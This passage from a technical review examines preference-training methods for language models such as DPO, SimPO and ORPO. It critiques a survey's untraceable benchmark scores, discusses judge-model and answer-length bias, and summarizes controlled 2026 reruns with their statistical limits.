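Two more rows cover Gemma-2-9B-it, one trained with SimPO and the other with WPO, which gives more weight to training pairs the model itself would likely write.

SimPO leads all three judge-scored columns. PPO leads on GSM8K, where the scores of the six trained models span only 1.5 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 73 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the column can hardly separate the methods. Any ranking a reader takes from this table therefore comes from the judge scores.

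The caption also mentions safety results on Anthropic's dialogues, but the table has no column for them, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a default method. Meng and colleagues list safety among SimPO's limitations, because the loss does not explicitly account for it and their training data focused mainly on helpfulness.

### From the table to a default

Raheja and Pochhi write that for most practitioners SimPO "offers the best trade-off of simplicity, stability, and performance". These three claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

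The claim about performance depends on the judges' scores. On GSM8K, which doesn't use a judge, PPO scores 74.3 with four to eight times the resources of the starting model, SimPO scores 73.9 with 1.2 times, and ORPO scores 73.1 with no increase. Without the judges' scores, SimPO would still be a defensible choice, but so would ORPO, which uses fewer resources and trails SimPO by less than one standard error.

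Readers can confirm that SimPO is simpler without a benchmark, because its loss has no reference model. The cost column has no stated source or unit, but its figure for SimPO is 20 per cent lower than its figure for DPO, and Meng and colleagues measured roughly the same reduction in run time on eight H100 GPUs. They also measured about 10 per cent less memory use, though they note that a less common implementation of DPO would need no more memory than SimPO.

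That saving is for a single run, and SimPO has one more setting to tune than DPO. The SimPO paper used a search grid four times the size of DPO's, so at the survey's prices a full search would cost about three times as much as one for DPO. Good settings also vary a lot. With better preference labels for Llama 3, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, far above the ranges they had searched before (2.0 to 2.5 and 0.3 to 1.6).

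No column measures stability, so that claim has to come from theory. The survey's general formula for offline losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Psi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $z$ is the term inside the DPO loss. Choosing $\Psi(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$ gives DPO, and $\Psi(z) = (z-1)^2$ gives IPO. At $z = 3$ the DPO loss is 0.05 and still falling, while the IPO loss is 4, because IPO penalizes a lead that overshoots its target. The formula makes this difference clear. Raheja and Pochhi list SimPO among its special cases too, but SimPO doesn't fit, since it has no $\pi_{ref}$ and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. Their formal result covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF.

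The survey also attributes SimPO's success to its margin, which it describes as explicit regularization that DPO lacks. But the margin only increases the lead required of the preferred answer and does not keep the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that raising the margin lowered the probability of preferred answers and eventually made the model worse. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that without regularization against a reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. The survey includes a theorem that training without a KL penalty can make a model give the same favoured answer every time. By that reasoning, SimPO should look riskier than DPO, yet the survey's decision guide rates SimPO higher for stability.

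The guide also departs from the theorem on data coverage. It marks DPO as unsuitable for limited or biased data but marks IPO and SimPO as suitable. The theorem can't justify this difference, because it names IPO alongside DPO, and SimPO is also an offline method.

*KTO*, which the results table cites, concludes that the best loss depends on the setting and that developers should choose one deliberately "instead of defaulting to any one loss".

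### Where the numbers come from

The table has a citation beside each method, which a reader could easily take for the source of the scores. The PPO citation is a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, and the DPO and IPO citations are the original papers from 2023. *ORPO* appeared in March 2024 and compared its models with Llama 2 and Zephyr models. Meta did not release Llama 3 until April 2024, so these four citations can identify only the method. The SimPO and KTO citations could be sources for the scores, because the SimPO paper came after Llama 3 and the current version of *KTO* includes experiments with Llama 3.

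Meng and colleagues report results for every method in the table except PPO. These are their LC win rates on Llama-3-8B, where ArmoRM is the stronger of the two reward models they used for labelling:

| Method | Survey | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM | Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.2 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 18.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| IPO | 24.8 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 46.8 |
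| KTO | 23.6 | 14.2 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| SimPO | 31.5 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| ORPO | 26.3 | 12.2 | 28.5 | 38.1 |

None of the survey's figures appears in its row. Only one of the 24 scores in these six rows has a match, ORPO's MT-Bench mark of 7.6, which Meng and colleagues report for Llama-3-Base with GPT-4 as judge. That match could easily be a coincidence, since the marks have only one decimal place. The PPO row cannot come from the SimPO paper, because Meng and colleagues left a comparison with PPO to future work. The survey's 3.1-point lead for SimPO over PPO therefore has no identifiable source.

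The two Gemma rows are easier to trace. The SimPO paper reports the LC win rate of 72.4 and the Arena-Hard score of 59.1, though no MT-Bench score for Gemma. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports the LC win rate of 76.7, but its main text has neither of the survey's other two scores for that model.

Raheja and Pochhi describe no training runs of their own and don't explain how they compiled the Llama 3 rows. The mismatch means readers can't check the numbers, but it isn't evidence of how the numbers arose.

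Some conclusions change with the numbers. ORPO scores 1.2 points above DPO on LC win rate in the survey, but 6.0 to 11.8 points below it in the SimPO paper. *AlphaDPO* (2024), a paper on another variant of DPO, also reports ORPO well below DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 31.6 for ORPO and 40.2 for DPO. SimPO leads DPO by 6.4 points in the survey, but by only 3.8 to 5.5 on Llama 3 in the SimPO paper.

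The difference on GSM8K matters most to a developer. In the survey, every method scored higher in mathematics than the starting model, with SimPO gaining 1.8 points. In the three Llama 3 comparisons by Meng and colleagues, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score by 13 to 18 points.

The survey's columns are also much more strongly correlated with one another than the measured ones are. For the five methods in the table above, the rank correlation between LC win rate and GSM8K is 0.9 in the survey. In the SimPO paper it is −0.7 on Llama-3-Base and −0.8 on Llama-3-Instruct with PairRM labels. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, but a reader could not tell from the survey that a method with a high win rate might do poorly at arithmetic.

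### Length as a fault of training alone

Raheja and Pochhi list "length hacking" in their table of failures, with reward-model bias as the cause and length normalization as the remedy. They write that human annotators and reward models prefer longer answers even when quality is equal. They do not mention judge models, and they never ask whether a judge's preference for length affects their own results table.

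The survey's warning about overoptimization also applies to its own first three columns of results. As training moves a model away from its starting point, the score from an imperfect reward model keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. A judge model is also an imperfect scorer, and researchers who choose their settings by AlpacaEval win rate are optimizing against it.

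Normalization is also a less reliable cure than the survey implies. These are the average lengths of AlpacaEval answers, in characters, from Meng and colleagues:

| Setting | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 |

SimPO doubled the length of answers in the first setting and shortened them only in the last. Some of this growth may be useful, since the Base models started with short answers. On held-out answers, normalization reduced SimPO's correlation between length and average log-probability from 0.82 to 0.34, compared with 0.59 for DPO. But its effect on the length of generated answers varied. On Mistral-Instruct, removing normalization lengthened Arena-Hard answers from 539 to 679 tokens and slightly shortened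 AlpacaEval answers, from 2,193 to 2,067 characters. The guide nevertheless gives SimPO its highest rating for developers worried about verbosity.

The survey uses the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which is the better choice, but it reports the Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores without commenting on length.

### What holds up without the table

The survey's questions about a method are useful whichever method performs best. A developer who asks whether the data covers the answers a model might give, or what keeps the model near its starting point, will understand the options better than one who compares win rates. The guide's advice is also conditional. For example, it recommends PPO when the data is limited and the budget allows it. The survey describes the evidence on PPO and DPO as "nuanced".

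The survey's most valuable point may be that data matters more than the algorithm. Raheja and Pochhi take this from a study by Ivison and colleagues, and suggest that the field "may be optimizing the wrong variable". If they are right, a developer would gain less from the method they recommend as a default than from better preference pairs.

### What a results table should state

A reader can interpret a table of judge scores only with some further facts about each row:

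- The judge and its version. Meng and colleagues had two judges mark the same DPO model on MT-Bench, and it got 7.0 from GPT-4 Turbo and 8.0 from GPT-4. For DPO on the same base model, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports 9.1. The six trained Llama models in the survey span half a point. On Arena-Hard, *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes a marked difference from the SimPO paper's results to its use of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as judge.
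- Whether the score is raw or corrected, and for what. In *AlphaDPO*, a Gemma 2 model trained with DPO has an Arena-Hard score of 58.8 raw, 55.6 with length control and 43.9 with style control.
- The average length of the answers. In *AlphaPO* (2025), which reran both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO and DPO have almost the same raw win rate (36.9 and 36.8), but SimPO leads by 2.9 points after length control. The lengths help to explain this, because SimPO's answers were 7 per cent shorter.
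- The exact base model and training data. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives DPO an LC win rate of 13.9 on Llama-3-8B and 26.3 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With ArmoRM labels the figure reaches 48.2 in the SimPO paper. A table could label all three "DPO, Llama-3-8B".
- The source of each row, including whether the compilers trained the model, tested someone else's or copied a published score. A citation for the method is not enough.
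- The uncertainty. The SimPO paper gives standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points for win rates of around 30 per cent. If the survey's scores are equally uncertain, its table can't separate ORPO, DPO, IPO and KTO, and SimPO's lead over PPO is less than two standard errors. On MT-Bench, Zhou and colleagues saw scores move by up to 0.1 when the judge marked the same answers again, and 0.1 is the whole of SimPO's lead over PPO there.

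Intervals can also expose mistakes. *AlphaPO* lists an Arena-Hard score of 33.4 for one DPO model, with a 95 per cent interval from 35.5 to 38.0, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

Most of these facts were available for SimPO on Llama 3, as a comparison of the survey's entry with the Llama-3-Instruct result in the SimPO paper shows:

| | Survey | SimPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
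| Training pairs | Not given | The model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by PairRM |
| Judge and baseline | Not given | GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) for both |
| LC win rate | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| Raw win rate | Not given | 40.5 |
| Standard error | Not given | 1.4 |
| Average answer length | Not given | 1,825 characters |
| Source of the score | Cites the SimPO paper, which does not contain it | The authors' own training run |

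## What controlled reruns find when methods get equal treatment

One preference-training method can have a higher published win rate than another because its loss is better, because its developers tuned it more thoroughly, or because they were lucky with the prompts or the training run. Researchers have to rerun the methods under the same conditions to separate these causes. Four papers from 2026 do this in different ways. In their reruns, many gaps between close relatives of DPO are no larger than the noise, but a broader difference between two families of losses remains.

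### How large a lead 805 prompts can show

If every verdict is a plain yes or no, a win rate of $p$ per cent on $n$ prompts has a standard error, in percentage points, of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(100-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate of 25 per cent on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.2 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 4.2 points, to reach the usual 95 per cent threshold. Scores of 25 and 28 per cent are therefore compatible with two equally good methods.

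Many papers instead check whether two confidence intervals overlap, which is a stricter test. Each score here has an interval of about 3 points on either side, so the intervals overlap until the scores are about 6 points apart. Two scores 5 points apart differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

The formula slightly overstates the standard error because the judge's verdicts are graded probabilities. For a DPO model with a raw win rate of 20.0 per cent, the formula gives a standard error of 1.41, while *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.18.

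Pairing the verdicts by prompt usually reduces the error further, since some instructions are hard for both models. Only the prompts on which the two models get different verdicts affect the comparison. If $d$ is the share of such prompts, the difference between two similar scores has a standard error of about $100\sqrt{d/n}$. Two unrelated sets of verdicts at 25 per cent would differ on about 302 of the 805 prompts, which gives the threshold of 4.2 points again. If the verdicts differ on only half as many prompts, the threshold falls to 3.0. This calculation is not possible in a survey that has only the two models' total scores.

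Variation between training runs raises the threshold again. The order of the training data is partly random, so training the same model twice with the same loss produces two slightly different models. Testing one of them on more prompts does not remove this variation. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point and each method has a single run, the paired threshold rises from 3.0 back to 4.1. The 1 point is only an illustration, because none of the three papers here with judge scores reports this variation.

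Choosing the best of several settings also inflates a score. If 16 settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score would be 2.7 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same prompts, which makes their errors correlated.

### Twenty losses on school mathematics

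*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, with DPO and 19 variants of it. Each method got five runs with different random seeds but the same code, starting model and data. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and the score was the share of GSM8K test problems the model solved.

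With 19 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 62 per cent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so that a variant had to reach a p-value below 0.0026. These are some of the results:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation over five seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
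|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

None of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. This does not show that the other losses are equally good, because with five runs per method and a standard deviation of about 2 points, a difference has to reach roughly 6 points to pass the corrected significance threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points may well be real. Li claims that the design could detect differences of 1 point, but the spreads in the table are too large for that. The seeds are also a problem, because 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss value under all five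 seeds, yet their test scores vary, and it is unclear why.

SimPO's low score is probably due largely to its settings. Li used default settings instead of tuning each method, and lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Meng and colleagues tried only values of $\beta$ at least 20 times as high in their main experiments. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer's average log-probability has to exceed the other answer's by 5 to meet the margin, which means its tokens must be, on average, about 150 times as probable. Hardly any pair will reach that, so the loss keeps pushing almost equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly.

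Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on mathematics data with larger Qwen 2.5 models and found that the best $\beta$ was 20, 200 times Li's value. Their 7B model solved 78.9 per cent of GSM8K when trained with SimPO, 4.0 points less than when trained with DPO. The two studies used different data and starting models, so they are not directly comparable, but a well-tuned SimPO is unlikely to trail DPO by 11.5 points.

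Li ranks the design choices by their approximate effect on GSM8K: 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, 9 for online reinforcement learning over offline methods, and 1 for the loss. Much of the 50-point effect reflects how good the models were before this training. The 1-point estimate for the loss is close to the spread between DPO, IPO and KTO in the early runs, which was 0.7 points at 0.5B parameters and 1.2 at 1.5B. Li later found a bug that had given every run the same data order, regardless of seed. In the corrected runs at 1.5B, the three methods are 3.2 points apart, so 1 point is too low an estimate even for these three.

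The rankings also changed with model size:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. In this table, Li used LoRA only for the 7B models. LoRA saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave nearly the same scores, so model size is the more likely cause of the reversal.

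Part of the reversal comes from formatting, so a benchmark scored on accuracy can also reward style. The scores above count an answer only if the number appears in the required form. The 3B starting model scores 10.7 by this rule but 62.9 under a more flexible rule that also looks for the number elsewhere. At 7B, the flexible rule puts DPO first with 85.0 and SimPO fourth with 81.0. If each model gets the better of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points. Even the original 2.0-point lead is within the test's sampling error.

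These results do not show which loss makes a better chatbot, because all the training pairs concerned school mathematics and no test measured the quality of open-ended answers. The gaps did not even carry over to other accuracy-scored benchmarks. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 points on the harder MATH test.

Computing for the whole project cost about $705. Reruns on chat data with larger models cost far more. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, used about 651 days of GPU time.

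### How much the settings matter within DPO

Using the same settings for every method is a poor way to treat them equally if their best settings differ. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied only DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ and found that the best settings differ a great deal even for one loss. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tested every setting on four judge-scored chat benchmarks and seven accuracy-scored benchmarks.

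At 4B, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart. Elo is the Bradley-Terry scale in units where 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the judge would prefer the best model to the worst in about 84.5 per cent of comparisons. The best setting scored only 176 points above the model before DPO, and the worst settings scored below it. SimPO's LC leads over DPO in the SimPO paper convert to about 30 to 75 points. The conversion is rough because the judges and prompts were different, but a badly chosen setting can clearly lower a model's score by more than a better loss would raise it.

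Mahadik and colleagues also examined which benchmarks are useful for choosing a setting. They ranked the settings on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The last column compares two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, on the combined chat scores of nine settings. All figures are Spearman correlations:

| Model size | Among the chat benchmarks | Among the accuracy-scored benchmarks | Between the two judges |
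|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

From 1.7B upwards, the chat benchmarks agree fairly well with each other. This supports using judge models, since a developer who picks a setting on one chat benchmark will probably do well on the others. But the chat benchmarks also share a judge, so a bias of that judge would make them agree too, and the two judges may share biases. The accuracy-scored benchmarks disagree partly because they test different skills, from physical common sense to mathematics, so their low agreement does not make any one of them a bad test.

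The best settings for chat benchmarks can differ from the best settings for accuracy-scored benchmarks. At 4B, chat scores were best with a learning rate of 0.0000004, while accuracy was best at five times that rate. For SimPO on Llama 3, the higher rate gave better judge scores instead, so developers have no simple rule for correcting the conflict.

A good setting for one model may be a bad one for another. When Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings on the chat benchmarks, the rankings were similar for the two smallest models and similar among the three larger ones, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Changing the preference data had an even stronger effect. When they replaced their main dataset with UltraFeedback, the best overall setting became the worst of the nine at both 8B and 14B. They trained each setting only once, so some of these reversals may be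 due to chance.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) had already separated the effects of data and algorithm and found that data mattered more, though it covered only a few algorithms. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the choice of data also affected which settings were best, so a comparison of two losses with fixed settings may come out differently on another dataset.

### Reporting a small lead

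In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) gave their own method and DPO the same number of attempts. AdaDPO is meant to correct an imbalance in DPO's training steps. If a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.10 and the other answer 0.02, the DPO loss is only a fifth as sensitive to the first probability as to the second. To reduce this imbalance, AdaDPO raises $\beta$ for the preferred answer by a factor of at most 2.

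They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. These are the best results:

| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Printed standard error | Arena-Hard, with 95 per cent interval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.4 | 44.5 | 1.8 | 42.9 (41.1 to 44.6) | 8.01 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3 | 46.1 | 1.8 | 41.5 (39.7 to 43.1) | 8.03 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the results on two of the three benchmarks well. They report intervals for Arena-Hard and conclude that DPO's 1.4-point lead is not significant. They also draw no conclusion from AdaDPO's lead of 0.02 on MT-Bench, because it is smaller than the test can resolve.

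The paper is less careful with AlpacaEval 2, where it presents a length-controlled (LC) lead of 1.9 points as a win. Each score has a standard error of 1.8, so two independent scores would have to differ by about 5 points to be significant at the 5% level. A test that paired the scores by prompt would lower that threshold, but the paper reports no such test.

The better evidence for AdaDPO is that it had the higher LC win rate at 13 of the 16 combinations. If each result were an independent coin flip, 13 or more wins would occur about once in 94 tries. However, the results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same prompts for the same judge and neighbouring settings produce similar models. On raw win rate, AdaDPO was ahead at only 9 of 16, close to the 8 expected by chance. AdaDPO may therefore be slightly better than DPO after length correction on this one base model.

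The starting model's score also varies between papers, which is a further reason for caution. Before any preference training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an LC win rate of 28.5 per cent in this paper, compared with 26.0 in the SimPO paper and 22.9 in *RainbowPO*. Differences in how the researchers generated the answers may be the cause. The spread of 5.6 points for a single model is about three times AdaDPO's lead. A survey that compares methods using scores from different papers adds this discrepancy to its other sources of error.

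### Gaps that survive equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the best evidence for real differences between losses. They compared eight methods on chat data, starting each from the same supervised model and tuning the settings for each.

Their ORPO results show how much the rest of the training procedure can affect a method's score. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its usual one-stage form had an LC win rate of 14.8 per cent, compared with 23.4 for DPO after a separate supervised stage. When the researchers gave ORPO the same separate stage and removed the supervised term from its loss, it scored 24.1. The 8.6-point deficit had come from the order of training, not from the way ORPO compares two answers.

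Supporters of ORPO could object that its main attraction is having a single training stage, so the altered version is no longer ORPO. They could add that the supervised term may protect other skills, as it did SimPO's mathematical ability. The result still means that a low survey score for ORPO is not evidence against its preference term.

For the main comparison, the researchers also added a $\beta$ to ORPO and to a similar method, ASFT, which had none. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with every method. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores come from GPT models as judges, and the MT-Bench marks from Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer:

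| Method | Type of loss | Settings tried | Best LC win rate | Average of top three | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (altered) | Pairwise | 24 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
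| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| ASFT (altered) | Pointwise | 24 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. A pointwise loss also depends on how high each score is. Suppose the preferred answer has a score of 2 and the other has 0. The pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is 0.13, and the pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$ is 0.82. If training lowers both scores by 1, the gap stays the same, so the pairwise loss does too. The pointwise loss falls to 0.63, so part of pointwise training goes toward a change that doesn't improve the ranking.

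The four pairwise methods are within 1.4 points of each other on LC win rate, and their order is not stable, since ORPO has the best single result but the lowest average over its three best settings. Noise can easily produce gaps this small.

The gap between the two groups is larger. On average, the pairwise methods lead by 5.1 points on LC win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the division into pairwise and pointwise gives the largest lead on every judge-scored measure. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014, for each measure. More tuning does not explain the lead either, because the pointwise methods had at least as many settings as any pairwise one.

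Response length accounts for part of the pairwise methods' lead. On Llama 3.1 8B, the length correction reduced their lead in win rate from 7.4 points to 5.1. On Llama 3.2 3B, it reduced the lead from 1.5 points to 0.5, which was no longer significant (p = 0.057). A survey using raw win rates would have reported a clear advantage for pairwise methods at both sizes.

The result held on a second base model, Mistral 7B, where every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Some of the standard errors reported for the Mistral LC win rates, including one of 0.06, are far too small to cover the uncertainty from 805 verdicts. But the argument does not depend on them, since the same division appeared on both base models.

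SimPO's lead over DPO held up less well. In the SimPO paper, SimPO led from all four starting points, which is too regular for chance alone. In the new comparison, it was 0.8 points ahead of DPO on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 points behind on Llama 3.2 3B. On the 8B model, SimPO was tried with only seven settings, all with the same learning rate, so more tuning might have restored some of its lead.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses use up a model's limited capacity by adjusting the average score for each prompt, and that this matters mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. To support this, they trained very small networks on artificial data. Pairwise and pointwise losses did equally well when all prompts had the same average score. When the averages differed, pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, but the gap disappeared in larger ones. On an easy summarization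 task, too, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2 and 92.6 per cent, and the pointwise APO-Zero had the highest.

A judge's stylistic bias could still favour pairwise losses on both chat models, so the researchers repeated the comparison on six mathematics tests, where answers can be marked right or wrong. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped. With the 14B model, the pairwise methods averaged between 31.5 and 32.8 per cent and the pointwise ones between 30.8 and 31.0. The difference did not appear on every test, and the pointwise Cal-DPO scored highest on GSM8K.

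They also trained two other ways of scoring an answer, each in a pairwise and a pointwise version that differed only in the type of loss. The pairwise version had the higher average on both model sizes, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. These gaps are smaller than those on the chat benchmarks, but they can't have come from a judge's preference for length or style.
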